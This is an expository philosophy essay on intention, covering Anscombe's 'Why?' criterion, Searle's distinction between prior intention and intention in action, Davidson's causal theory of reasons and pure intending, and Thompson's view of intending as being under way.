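# Prior intention and intention in action: which actions need an intention formed beforehand

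## Three uses of the word intention

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as opposed to what merely happens to them, and intention is one of its central concepts. On Monday a woman decides to phone a friend the next day, and on Tuesday she phones. She had the intention before she acted on it. A man notices someone waving at him from across the street and waves back. He formed no intention beforehand, but he waved on purpose. When the wind blows a door shut, it does so without any purpose.

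Most people would group the phone call with the wave and leave the wind out, because the call and the wave were both intentional. It is harder to say what the two have in common. If the call was intentional because it carried out the intention the woman formed on Monday, then the wave must be intentional for some other reason, since it had no earlier intention to carry out. Perhaps the wave involved an intention that began with it, or perhaps doing something intentionally is not a matter of carrying out an intention.

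### Anscombe's three heads

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished three ways of speaking about intention, and most later writers have kept them. The first is an *intention for the future*, as when the woman intends on Monday to phone on Tuesday. The second is *intentional action*, as when the man waves intentionally. The third is the *intention with which* someone acts, meaning their further aim. The woman may have phoned with the intention of inviting her friend to dinner.

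Strictly, the first of Anscombe's three uses is the *expression* of intention, as when someone says "I am going to phone her tomorrow". *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* (2017) notes that readers commonly take her to mean having or forming an intention. The difference matters for interpreting Anscombe, but the wider debate is about the intention itself, whether or not anyone voices it.

Anscombe argues that we should look for one concept behind the three uses, because each use taken alone suggests something false about the others. Richard Holton quotes the argument at length in *Anscombe I*, a set of lecture notes on her book. Someone who thinks only of plans will say that intention always concerns the future, but the wave is a counterexample. Someone struck by the counterexample may conclude that the word "intentional", misleadingly, has little to do with the word "intention". A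 third person, starting from further aims, may want to call an action intentional only if the agent did it for the sake of something else, but people doodle on purpose and for no particular reason. Anscombe found it implausible that the word simply has several senses, as "bank" has. "Intention" does not look like an ambiguous word, and she took the temptation to treat it as one for a sign that we do not yet understand the concept.

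She also had a more positive reason to expect unity. If you ask someone why they are going upstairs, they might answer "I am going to fetch my camera", "I am fetching my camera", or "in order to fetch my camera". The first answer has the form of an intention for the future, the second describes an action in progress, and the third gives an aim, but here any of them would do equally well. Holton points out in *Anscombe II* that Anscombe claimed only that the three divisions are equivalent "to a certain extent". One can occur without the others in particular cases, but we still need to explain why they so generally occur together.

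According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task of the philosophy of intention is to find what unites the three uses. The usual method is to treat one use as basic and explain the others through it, but each choice makes some case hard to explain. If the intention with which someone acts is basic, the hard case is doodling. If intentional action is basic, it is a person who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. If an intention formed in the mind beforehand is basic, it is the wave. In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection of papers that go back to 1963, the American philosopher Donald Davidson acknowledged that he had changed his mind about which use is basic. He had started with the intention with which a person acts, expecting that intending to do something would then be easy to explain. It turned out to be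 the hardest of the three, and he came to think that the other two depended on it.

### Before the act and during it

The wave is no longer an awkward case if an intention can exist without coming before the action. The distinction between *prior intention* and *intention in action* is meant to allow for this, and *Some Remarks on Intention in Action* (McDowell, 2011) explains it in nearly everyday language. A prior intention is an intention to do something later. It predates the action that carries it out, if that action ever happens, since the person may forget, change their mind or meet an obstacle. An intention in action is an intention that someone is in the course of carrying out, so it exists at the same time as the action.

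McDowell's example is a pedestrian on the kerb who intends to cross the street when the light turns green. While she waits, she has a prior intention. Once she is walking, she has an intention in action. Another pedestrian might step off the kerb on the spur of the moment. He too is crossing on purpose, so he has an intention in action, but he had no prior intention.

The American philosopher John Searle drew the distinction in 1983 and is largely responsible for its wide use. One of his examples is a man who sits in a chair thinking about a philosophical problem, then suddenly gets up and starts to pace the room. Both are things he does, but he need not have formed an intention to do them beforehand. As Pacherie (2000) summarises Searle's view in *The content of intentions*, every action has an intention in action, but only some actions also have a prior intention. Searle did not require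 the intention in action to be conscious, so the man can have one without thinking about his pacing.

Other philosophers draw much the same distinction using different terms. Pacherie (2006), in *Towards a dynamic theory of intentions*, lists several pairs: Michael Bratman's future-directed and present-directed intentions, Myles Brand's prospective and immediate intentions, and Alfred Mele's distal and proximal intentions. These terms are not exact synonyms. A proximal intention, for instance, is an intention to do something now, whether or not the action has begun.

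Anscombe called the third use "intention in acting", which is easily confused with what Searle and McDowell call an intention in action. She meant the further aim of an action. While the woman is on the phone, her intention in action is to talk to her friend. Her further aim, the intention with which she talks, is to invite the friend to dinner. The doodler has an intention in action but no further aim.

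These definitions leave open two questions that philosophers dispute. The first is how the two intentions are related when a person has both. The pedestrian's intention on the kerb might be the same one she has halfway across, or it might be a separate state that produced a new intention when the light changed. The second is whether anyone who does something intentionally must have an intention to do that very thing.

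### One act, many descriptions

A single act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In Anscombe's example, a man sawing a plank is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and producing a great deal of sawdust. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's.

Davidson's version has become the standard one. A man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. Davidson held that the man did one thing, of which these are four descriptions. The man flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light. That gives his reason for flipping the switch but not a reason for alerting the prowler, which he did not do intentionally. Philosophers therefore say that an act is *intentional under a description*. The man's act is intentional under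 the description "flipping the switch" but not under the description "alerting the prowler".

Hamlet killed the man behind the arras, and that man was Polonius, so Hamlet killed Polonius. The inference fails if "intentionally" is added to the first claim. Hamlet intentionally killed the man behind the arras, but he did not intentionally kill Polonius, because he did not know who was there. Whether a killing was intentional therefore depends on how the victim is described, although whether it took place does not.

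For Davidson, an event is a person's action if what the person did is intentional under at least one description. He compared three ways of spilling coffee. In the first, I spill it on purpose. In the second, I deliberately empty my cup, believing it holds tea. In the third, you jog my hand. I spill the coffee intentionally only in the first, but Davidson counted the second as my action too, because I was emptying the cup on purpose. The third is not my action, because the spilling was not intentional under any description.

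Whether an action needed a prior intention depends on how the action is described. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to phone her friend, and the call also wakes the friend's baby. The woman has woken the baby, but her plan did not include that. Her plan may not even have included the parts of the call she performs on purpose, such as picking up the phone with her left hand.

### Moving an arm and an arm's moving

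The verb "move" has two uses, and confusing them has caused a good deal of trouble. It is transitive in "I move my arm", where it takes an object, and intransitive in "my arm moves", where it doesn't. If I move my arm, then my arm moves, but my arm might also move without my moving it, as when it jerks upwards because somebody tickles me in my sleep. "Open", "close", "melt", "burn" and "turn" behave in the same way. John Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, explains that the transitive verb means causing what the intransitive verb describes, so to melt butter is to cause it to melt, and to move an arm is to cause it to move.

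Some philosophers object that a person who simply moves her hand does not *cause* it to move, as she would if she used a lever or perhaps lifted it with her other hand. Hyman concedes that "she caused her hand to move" is ordinarily an odd thing to say, but replies that an odd or misleading remark can still be true. It would be odd to say of someone who has finished dinner that he began it, even though he did. Hyman's main argument is that no other explanation of verbs like "move" makes sense of how their two uses are connected. This seems right about what the verbs mean, but it doesn't explain what happens in a person when she moves her hand.

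The grammar matters because the claim that actions are bodily movements can mean either that my action is my arm's going up or that it is my raising of my arm. On the first reading, an arm's going up is only sometimes an action, and a theory has to explain what makes the difference. When I raise my arm, my arm goes up, and Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of the first fact once we take away the second. One natural answer is a special cause, and an intention is a good candidate for that cause. On the second reading, the arm's going up is the change that the action brings about, not the action itself, and "I raised my arm" already describes me as bringing it about.

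On Holton's reading, Wittgenstein probably meant to reject the idea that raising an arm is the arm going up plus something else, and Anscombe certainly did. Holton compares this to colour. Whatever is red is coloured, but no extra ingredient can be added to being coloured to get being red. Likewise, raising an arm entails that the arm goes up, but it does not follow that raising it consists of that movement and an extra ingredient.

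We can develop a theory of intention without settling that dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an ambitious project from a modest one. The ambitious project is to explain acting intentionally entirely in terms of events and states that are not themselves things anyone does. The modest project is to assume that I am raising my arm and explain what more is needed for me to be raising it intentionally. An argument against the ambitious project may not count against the modest one.

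The transitive verbs also apply to the wind, which moved the door and shut it. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes the wind an agent, but the verb "shut" cannot by itself distinguish the wind from the man who waves.

### Starting an action and keeping it going

If intentions help to produce actions, they might do so as triggering causes or as sustaining causes. A *triggering* cause is an earlier event or state that sets something off and need not last beyond the start, like the push that starts a sledge down a hill. A *sustaining* cause is present throughout, like a hand steering a bicycle, and without it the thing would stop or go astray.

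The early causal theories of action looked mainly at what comes before an action. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to this in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, he held that action differs from mere bodily movement in what happens while the agent is acting, and in particular in whether the agent's movements are under guidance at the time. For example, a woman who misdials a phone number notices, hangs up and tries again. A cause that only started her dialing would not explain the correction, because it would have had its effect before she noticed the mistake.

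Pacherie divides the functions that philosophers have given to intentions in a similar way. Before the action starts, an intention ends deliberation, prompts the agent to work out the means, and helps coordinate the plan with other plans and other people. Once the action starts, the intention triggers it, sustains it until it is complete, guides it, and helps the agent monitor progress and correct mistakes. The man who waves back seems to need an intention only for the second set of functions.

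The distinction between prior intentions and intentions in action, though, differs from the one between triggers and sustaining causes. An intention in action may start a movement as well as guide it. And if, as McDowell holds, the pedestrian's intention on the kerb is the same one she has in the middle of the road, then what began as a prior intention also sustains her crossing.

One of two separate questions is which intentional actions need a prior intention. The wave and the pacing suggest that some do not, but these actions are short and simple. They do not show that a person could build a house or emigrate without intending to beforehand.

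The other question is what role any intention, prior or not, plays in producing the action. A person can intend to do something and then do it without the intention playing any role. For example, someone may intend to skip breakfast and then skip it only because they forgot about it. They did what they intended, but not intentionally. Many philosophers think that what was missing was the right kind of causal connection between the intention and the outcome, whether triggering, sustaining or both. Anscombe denied that the connection between an intention and the act that executes it is causal at all.

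## Anscombe: intentional action as answering the question Why

Anscombe's account of intentional action starts from a question we can ask anyone who is acting, "Why are you doing that?" She proposed that an action is intentional if the question "Why?", taken in a particular sense, applies to it. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social because it begins with an exchange between people rather than with mental states. If you ask a man in the street why he is waving, he can answer "She waved at me", and his wave is intentional whether or not he planned it.

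We also ask why leaves fall, so the word "why" is not enough to identify intentional actions. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes three things someone asking "why" might want. If I tell you that the cafeteria is serving chips and you ask why I think so, you want evidence. If the lights go out and you ask why, you want a cause, such as a blown fuse. If someone walks out of a lecture and you ask why, you probably want their reason, perhaps that they needed coffee.

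Anscombe is interested in the question "Why?" as a request for the agent's reason. "Reason for acting" is about as hard to explain as "intentional", so she cannot simply define intentional action as action for which we can request a reason. Instead, she works by elimination, looking for replies that show the question did not apply.

### Replies that reject the question

For Anscombe, the question "Why?" does not apply if the agent's answer is "I was not aware I was doing that". A man who doesn't know that the plank he is sawing is Smith's would give this answer if asked why he was sawing Smith's plank, but he could say why he was sawing a plank. The question therefore applies to his act under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank".

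People are also aware of some movements they don't make on purpose, such as the jerk of the whole body that sometimes comes as they fall asleep. Anscombe could not exclude these by calling them involuntary, since that notion needs explaining as much as "intentional" does. She turned instead to how we know about them. You usually know whether your knee is bent without looking at it or relying on a sensation such as a tingle. Anscombe called this *knowledge without observation*. You know about the jerk in this way too, but you can learn its cause only by observation.

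Holton questions whether we know where our limbs are without observation, since many people regard the sense of limb position as a form of perception, which seems to make it a kind of observation. The contrast Anscombe needs still holds to some extent, because a patient who watches in a mirror while a machine moves her arm clearly knows about the movement differently from someone who moves her own arm.

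Someone who answers "For no particular reason" does not reject the question "Why?" Anscombe compares this to answering "None" when asked how much money you have in your pocket, where the question applies and the answer is zero. The doodler therefore acts intentionally although he has no reason. As Singh points out in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, this means that Anscombe distinguishes acting intentionally from acting for a reason. She added that the answer does not always make sense. If a man spent the morning carrying his furniture onto the roof and told us he had no particular reason, we could not make sense of him, even though we understood his words.

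### Mental causes

Suppose a man knocks a cup off the table and, when asked why, says "I saw a face at the window and it made me jump". He did not jump on purpose, even though he knew without observation that he jumped. He also knew the cause without having to investigate, unlike in the case of the jerk on the edge of sleep.

Anscombe called the face a *mental cause*. A mental cause is what people mention when asked what they saw, heard, felt or thought that led to an action, thought or feeling. It may be an event outside the person, like the face, or something that comes to mind. Mental causes can also lead to intentional actions. In an example from Speaks, a mental image of a book reminds someone that they have left it at home, and they turn back to fetch it. The image is the mental cause of their turning back, but their reason is to fetch the book.

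The hard cases are reasons that also refer to the past. "I killed him because he killed my brother" looks rather like "I jumped because I saw a face". Anscombe answered that the avenger thinks of the earlier killing as bad and of his own act as harm done in return. If we convinced him that he had done his victim a favour, his answer would no longer make sense as revenge. The man who jumped need not have thought that the face was good or bad, or that jumping would do anybody good or harm. Anscombe accepted that the line between causes and reasons is not always sharp. If I put something down because you told me to, it may be arbitrary whether we call your order a cause or a reason.

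Anscombe's readers disagree about how much this establishes. Speaks points out that in the passages on mental causes she claims only that some reasons are not *mental* causes, which leaves open that they are causes of another kind. Singh attributes to her the stronger view that reasons do not work as causes at all, and that they make sense of an action from the agent's point of view. She supports Singh's reading in her own summary in *Intention*, where she says flatly that a motive is not a cause. But the contrast between the avenger and the man who jumped does not prove the stronger view, because someone could accept everything she says about good and harm and still think that the avenger's thoughts caused the killing.

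The remaining answers mention something in the past that the agent regards as good or bad, put the action in a certain light ("out of friendship"), or mention something still to come. Speaks doubts that the criterion sorts actions correctly. A drunk man may feel himself falling, and feel that dizziness is making him fall, without falling on purpose. This example seems less damaging than Speaks thinks, since Anscombe separately excludes answers that only state a mental cause. Speaks's other example, self-deception, is harder to answer, because people who are wrong about why they are doing something may still be doing it intentionally.

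### The man at the pump

Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house whose inhabitants belong to the government. Somebody has contaminated the source with a slow, cumulative poison, and the man knows this and wants the inhabitants dead. If we ask him why he is moving his arm up and down, he can answer that he is working the pump. If we ask why he is working the pump, he can answer that he is replenishing the water supply, and if we ask why he is doing that, he can answer that he is poisoning the inhabitants.

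On Anscombe's view, the man performs one action with four descriptions, rather than four actions, and it is intentional under all of them. Each description after the first gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes, and the last gives the intention with which he does all the rest. So "poisoning the household" fits two of the three uses of "intention": it gives his further aim in pumping, and it describes something he is doing intentionally.

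The man is also wearing out the soles of his shoes, but this is not part of the series, because he would not mention it in answer to any of the questions. The four descriptions belong together partly because of the circumstances. Given the pump, the pipes and the poison, moving his arm *is* poisoning the household. But the man must also take each thing he does to be a way of doing the next. Someone who knows that his camera is in the cellar cannot be going upstairs to get it. The man must have some idea of how one thing will bring about the other, though that idea can be simple or even mistaken.

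The philosopher Elijah Millgram compares the descriptions to nested Russian dolls. In *The Intention of Intention* (2026), he stresses that a wider description need not refer to anything that happens later. In one of Anscombe's later examples, someone puts ink on paper and in doing so signs their name, joins a petition and keeps a promise, all at once.

The series has an outer limit. The man may hope that killing these people will lead to a utopia, but he has no real idea how it would. On Millgram's reading, bringing about utopia is therefore not a further description of what he is doing, and the series ends with the change of government. If we still ask what the point of it all is, the answer will be what Anscombe called a *desirability characterisation*, which describes what is good about an action without naming a further thing to be done. A person in a queue might be waiting in order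 to buy a ticket, and buying the ticket in order to ride the roller coaster. She rides it for fun, but having fun is not another task that she accomplishes by riding it.

If the man pumping the water knows it is poisoned but says he is only doing his job, his case raises a separate problem about effects that people foresee but do not aim at.

### Is there an extra feature?

It is tempting to suppose that something accompanies the movements of the man's arm and makes them intentional. Anscombe argued against this in section 19 of her book. The passage is very compressed, but with the help of Speaks and Millgram we can set it out as follows:

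1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that an extra feature, present at the time, makes a movement intentional.
2. An action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others, so this feature must settle which descriptions those are.
3. If the feature is an addition, then what we add it to is not yet intentional. Anscombe calls it "preintentional", and her candidate is the contracting of muscles in the arm.
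4. Whether a description like "replenishing the water supply" is true of the movement depends on the circumstances, such as where the pipes lead. The extra feature does not include these circumstances, so if it selects a description that is true of what is happening, that is only a happy accident.
5. But the connection between an intentional action and the description under which it is intentional is not an accident. So the extra feature cannot be what makes the action intentional.

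Millgram adds that without such a connection, any movement could be intentional under any description. Chopping vegetables, for example, could turn out to be enlisting in the army.

The obvious objection is that the extra feature could be an intention, which is a mental state. An intention to greet a friend is about greeting her, so it specifies a description. If it also causes and directs the movement of the arm, the fit between the two is not accidental. Speaks concludes that the argument has force against intrinsic physical features of the agent, but that it is unclear why it should apply to an intention that causes the movement in the right way. Millgram agrees that the argument alone should probably not convince anyone. A state that directs an action has to be sensitive to how the action is going and what is available, unlike a label attached afterwards. He also notes that the view Anscombe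 attacked is still the standard one, and that Michael Bratman, its most prominent defender, has read her carefully.

Anscombe had other arguments against locating intention in an inner event. I might say to myself "I hereby intend to be honest" as a joke, so saying it cannot be what intending is. The intention also cannot be the muscle contractions that start the movement, because people can know that they are pumping while knowing almost nothing about their muscles. Speaks observes that she did not consider the now common view that intentions are brain states, which count as intentions because of their relations to other states and to the world.

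Millgram defends Anscombe by arguing that section 19 makes a different point when read together with the pump example. On this reading, the order that runs from moving the arm to the poisoning is the *form* of the action in Aristotle's sense, the arrangement that makes the parts into this action. The intention is this form, and the form can't lie alongside the action any more than a statue's shape can lie next to the bronze. Mental states may put this form into effect, but how they do so is a question for cognitive scientists.

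Two men might move their arms in exactly the same way, one poisoning a household on purpose and the other exercising. Anscombe's opponents want to know what makes it true that the first man's movements have the order and the second man's do not. Calling this a matter of implementation seems to me to change the subject, at least from their point of view, and it does not show that philosophers can ignore the question. Anscombe's own answer lies in what the first man knows.

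### Practical knowledge

The man at the pump can say what he is doing without looking, but whether water is reaching the house is a fact about the world that an onlooker would have to check. Anscombe held that the man and the onlooker know the same thing in different ways. She rejected the view that there are two objects of knowledge, an inner intention that the man knows directly and an outer process that he has to observe.

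She illustrated the difference with a man who goes shopping with a list, followed by a detective who writes down everything he buys. At the end the two lists may be identical. But suppose the shopper's list says "butter" and he has put margarine in his basket. If the detective has written "butter", his record is wrong and he should correct it. The shopper's mistake was in what he did, so crossing out "butter" on his own list wouldn't correct it.

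Anscombe called the knowledge people have of their own intentional actions *practical knowledge* and, borrowing a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, described it as "the cause of what it understands". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she meant a formal cause and not an efficient one. An efficient cause produces something, as a carpenter produces a table, while a formal cause is the structure that makes it a table. Her example is someone who directs a building project without ever seeing the site, and so knows about the project without observing it. The workers' various movements amount to building that house because they are carrying out the director's plan. In much the same way, the pumper's understanding of what he is doing, and why, makes his movements an intentional poisoning. Anscombe later explicitly denied that the intention was also an efficient cause.

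Speaks objects that this reverses the order of explanation, since my walking to the fridge intentionally explains why I know without observation that I am doing it. But if practical knowledge is a formal cause, neither has to come first, because the knowledge is part of what acting intentionally consists in. In that case, anyone who acts intentionally must have this knowledge, and there are apparent counterexamples. Davidson described a man who tries to make ten carbon copies at once by pressing hard as he writes. He doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but if all ten come out, he seems to have made them intentionally.

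One reply weakens the claim to require only that whoever acts intentionally does *something* in the belief that they are doing it. The man meets this requirement, since he believes that he is writing. Speaks accepts this, but points out that the weaker claim no longer determines which descriptions an action is intentional under, which is what Anscombe wanted. The American philosopher Michael Thompson replies more boldly that the man does know he is making ten copies, because this only means that he is engaged in making them, and he can always press harder on a second attempt. Ozaltun (2016) quotes Thompson's remark that practical knowledge exists only while some of the action is still to come.

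This helps with the copies, but less with a pumper who believes he is replenishing the water supply when the water is running down the hillside through a hole in the pipe. Anscombe herself asked how a director's knowledge could be knowledge if nobody carried out the orders, but her answer is hard to make out. Millgram adds cases in which people seem to act on purpose without a clear grasp of what they are doing, such as someone learning a new skill or an artist in the middle of a work.

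### "I am going to" and "I am doing"

The same question also distinguishes predictions from expressions of intention. Speaks gives the example of a student who says "I am going to fail this exam". If you ask why and she replies that she has failed all the others, she has given evidence, and her statement was a prediction. If she replies that she wants to annoy her parents, she has given a reason for failing, and the same words expressed an intention.

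Anscombe thought that once she had explained intentional action and the intention with which people act, intention for the future needed no further theory. A statement about what one will do expresses an intention when the question "Why?", in her special sense, applies to it. She saw no sharp boundary between "I am doing it" and "I am going to do it", so either could explain the trip upstairs for the camera.

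This is why an intentional action needs no prior intention on her account. Whether the question applies depends on what the agent is doing and how the agent understands it, not on anything earlier. The man who waves back also doesn't need a special inner state that begins with his wave. It is enough that he knows he is waving and can answer the question, even if the answer is "I just felt like it".

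Anscombe thought that intentional action in general depends on the other uses of intention. If nobody ever acted with a further aim or expressed an intention for the future, the only possible answer to "Why?" would be "For no particular reason". She argued that we could not then distinguish intentional actions from involuntary gasps, and there would be no such thing as intentional action. Speaks replies that we can perhaps imagine a world in which somebody performs a single intentional action, for no reason. People there might lack the *concept* of intentional action, but the action could still be intentional. Even if Anscombe is right, her conclusion is about human life as a whole and does not require any particular action to have an intention behind it.

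### Intending as being under way

Thompson took the closeness of "I am doing" and "I am going to do" much further. In *Life and Action* (2008) he argued that to intend to do something is already to be under way with doing it intentionally, rather than to be in a mental state, although one may have made so little progress that it would be odd to say so. English gives this some support, since we can say today that "Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before Kieran has done anything about it. Being under way does not guarantee success. A woman who steps off the kerb is crossing the road, even if a car hits her a moment later.

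The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two main arguments for Thompson's view. First, the view explains why we always intend *to do* something, since what we are in the middle of is an action, not a proposition. Second, it explains why we can account for an action by citing either a further action or an intention. If a woman is boiling water because she is making tea, it seems to follow that she is boiling it because she intends to make tea. On Thompson's view, this is because both explanations refer to the same action in progress. *Action as a form of temporal unity* (Lavin 2015) also takes Anscombe to offer an alternative to treating actions as events with psychological causes, and describes an action as a distinctive kind of process.

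If Thompson is right, a prior intention is the earliest phase of the action rather than something that comes before the action and causes it.

The difficulty is that people seem able to intend things they have not begun to do. Someone who buys flour and eggs for a cake has prepared to bake, but we would not normally say that she has started baking. And if I intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow afternoon, I have nothing to prepare. Thompson can say that I am under way in a very minimal sense, but if I can be under way with blinking while asleep the night before, it is hard to see what "under way" adds to "intending". Some intentions also do not correspond to any one action. I may intend not to get hit by a car on my way home, or intend to have either a drink with dinner or dessert afterwards, but not both. It is not obvious what I am under way with in either case.

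Mistakes raise a harder problem. Suppose a woman intends to walk home by the shortest route and has already taken a wrong turn. If she is no longer under way with walking home by the shortest route, she still intends to do it, and the view is false. If she is still under way with it, she is under way with something that has become impossible, and her steps are taking her another way. It is then hard to see what directs them at the shortest route, other than an intention in her mind. A follower of Anscombe might answer that the turn is wrong only because she is walking home by the shortest route, just as getting margarine is a mistake only because the shopper is buying what is on his list. But an intention in her mind would also make the turn wrong, without requiring her to be under way with a walk she can no longer complete.

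## Davidson: reasons as causes, and intending without acting

When Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, he was mainly responsible for ending that consensus, and people now often regard the view that reasons cause actions as an obvious truth. In Davidson's first theory, beliefs and desires cause actions. Intentions are not states of mind at all, so the theory does not include a prior intention that causes the action. He changed his view when he tried to explain how someone can intend to do something without ever taking a step towards it.

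### Primary reasons

Davidson defined a *primary reason* as a favourable attitude, which he called a *pro attitude*, towards actions of a certain kind, together with the belief that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral views, social conventions and passing urges. They need not involve thinking that the action is worth doing. A man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never believe, even as he gives in, that it is a good idea.

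The man who comes home and flips the switch wants to turn on the light. This want is general, since many different actions would satisfy it, not only one particular flip at one precise moment. His belief that flipping this switch will turn on the light connects the want to what he does. Together, the want and the belief give him a primary reason for flipping the switch, but not for alerting the prowler.

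Davidson could also account for the doodler. If wanting includes every kind of pro attitude, someone who says he is doodling for no reason means that he has no reason beyond wanting to doodle. Anscombe had said that such a person acts intentionally without a reason. Davidson's reading lets us define an intentional action as one done for a reason.

Davidson argued that the phrase "the intention with which James went to church" is *syncategorematic*, which means that it contributes to the meaning of a sentence without standing for anything by itself. It therefore doesn't name something in James, though it looks as if it does. The sentence "James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother" describes his churchgoing more fully, in terms of his reason for it. It doesn't give the whole reason, since James might enjoy pleasing his mother or might think it his duty.

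### The argument from "because"

A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting to save him pain and also wanting him out of the way. Either desire, combined with a suitable belief, would make sense of the poisoning, but perhaps only one led to it. Davidson uses the case to show that we can be mistaken about which reason we acted on, but it also illustrates his main argument that reasons are causes.

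Both of the poisoner's motives make his action reasonable from his point of view, so this alone cannot distinguish the motive he acted on. We express the difference by saying that he acted *because* of that motive. Davidson proposed that this "because" is causal, so that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

His opponents thought they could explain the "because" in another way. A. I. Melden held that when a driver raises his arm to signal a turn, we explain the movement by redescribing it as signalling and placing it among the rules and habits of driving. Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes the action, but pointed out that we often redescribe events by mentioning their causes, as when we call an injury a burn. He also argued that placing the movement among those rules and habits is not enough to explain it. A driver may know that he ought to signal, know how, and raise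 his arm at the right moment, but do so for some other reason.

This is an argument by elimination. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, says the main consideration is that there is no real alternative. But *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004) argues that the reasoning fails and sketches a different account of action, and Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, offers another way to explain actions by the agent's own reasons. Whatever the merits of these alternatives, Davidson was right that his opponents must explain the difference between the poisoner's two motives. Anscombe would ask the poisoner why he did it, but his answer does not settle the matter if he can be sincerely mistaken.

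Davidson also answered the objection that reasons can't be causes because beliefs and desires are states, whereas causes are events. He replied that the onset of a state is an event. Someone may start wanting a melon on seeing one, and a driver notices at a certain moment that his turn is coming up. Another objection was that causation requires laws, and no strict law connects people's reasons with what they do. Davidson replied that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, though nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. For a reason to cause an action, there need only be a law that covers the two events under *some* description, perhaps a neurological one.

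Davidson said less about how we can know, without observation, what caused our own actions. He argued only that such knowledge is possible, and Speaks observes that this does not make it intelligible.

This theory does not require a prior intention. The driver wants to arrive safely, notices the turn he has to make and raises his arm. Davidson wrote that the intention with which he raises it "is no thing at all". The man who waves back needs only a wish to return the greeting and a belief that waving will do it.

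The theory does require something to come before the action. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, explains that for Davidson a cause must exist before the event it causes begins. This is one reason the desire has to be general. Before the man waves, there is no particular wave for him to want, so what he wants must be *a* wave.

The theory gives only necessary conditions for acting intentionally, because the reason must also cause the action in the right way. Davidson described a climber so unnerved by his wish to drop his companion that he loosens his grip unintentionally. Davidson did not think he could say what the right way for a reason to cause an action is.

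### Three ways of spilling coffee

The theory of primary reasons concerns actions done for a reason, but people also do things by accident. In "Agency" (1971), Davidson asked what makes an event somebody's action. The verb doesn't settle this, since "I spilled the coffee" is true in all three of his coffee cases, even the one in which you jog my hand. His criterion is that the event must be intentional under at least one description. This assumes that different descriptions can pick out a single event. When I mistake the coffee for tea, my spilling the coffee is the same event as my emptying the cup, which I do intentionally.

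The criterion explains why mistakes are actions. Nobody can misread a sign intentionally, but misreading a sign is still reading it, and the reading is intentional. Similarly, if a naval officer torpedoes and sinks the *Bismarck*, believing it is the *Tirpitz*, sinking the *Bismarck* is his action because he intentionally sank the ship in front of him. If a wave had thrown him against the firing button, the ship would still have sunk, but sinking it would not have been his action.

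We can also describe what a person does by its consequences. A queen moves her hand, poison runs into the king's ear and the king dies. Davidson argued that her killing the king is the same action as her moving her hand, described by its result, because once she has moved her hand she has nothing left to do. He followed Joel Feinberg in calling this the *accordion effect*, because we can stretch the description of an action to include more of its consequences or squeeze it to include fewer. He did not extend the effect to inanimate objects.

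The criterion puts no condition on what the agent planned. I can be the agent of spilling the coffee without having intended to spill it, either before or during the act. To use the criterion, however, we must already understand what it is to do something intentionally. Davidson looked for a way to explain agency without that notion and admitted that he had not found one. His critics have also questioned whether every action is intentional under some description, and *Agents and their actions* denies that every action is.

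### Intending without acting

In "Intending" (1978), Davidson considered someone who intends to build a squirrel house. This person may never have deliberated about it or decided to do it, and may never buy the wood or do anything else to build it. Davidson called this *pure intending*. His first theory explained intention through actions done with an intention, and pure intending involves no such action.

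According to *Prior intention* (2005), if we remove the causing of an action from Davidson's early theory, only the reason remains. But an intention can't simply be a reason that has not yet had its effect, because a person can have a reason to do something without intending to do it. In one of Davidson's examples, someone wants to go to London next week and could go, but does not intend to, because the trip would interfere with other things they want more.

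Davidson thought it incredible that pure intending could be a real state and yet have nothing to do with intentional action, as if plans involved a special state while ordinary actions needed only beliefs and desires. His example was writing the word "action". While I am writing the "a", most of the word is still to come, and my attitude towards writing the whole word seems no different from the one I had a moment before I started. Part of the intention is now being carried out, but that seems no reason for the attitude to change. He concluded that we have no reason to deny that an intention of exactly the same kind is present when the action comes.

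Bayne (2002), in *Pure Intentions*, objects that the intention does change. He draws on the British philosopher F. H. Bradley to distinguish a mere resolve about the future from the idea that guides an action in progress. Once the "a" is on the page, the writer intends to write "c", and after that "t". The intentions for each letter do change, but this does not show that the intention to write the whole word does. If anything, the writer's continuing intention to write the word explains why the next letter is "c". Davidson also allowed for one change, which is that the writer comes to believe it is now time for the "c".

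The argument is strongest for actions that take time. Davidson said that something like pure intending must be present in any intentional action that takes a while or needs preparation. But he wrote in the same essay that an intention often does not precede an intentional action. The writer may have begun the word without any plan, but halfway through she has an intention about the rest of it.

### Ten carbon copies

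Davidson argued that the state of intending to act is not a belief that one will act. His example is a writer who intentionally makes ten carbon copies without knowing whether he is succeeding. Davidson admitted that the writer is acting with an intention, and that pure intending might be different. But if a person can doubt whether he is now doing what he intends, it is hard to see why he could not doubt whether he will do tomorrow what he now intends to do.

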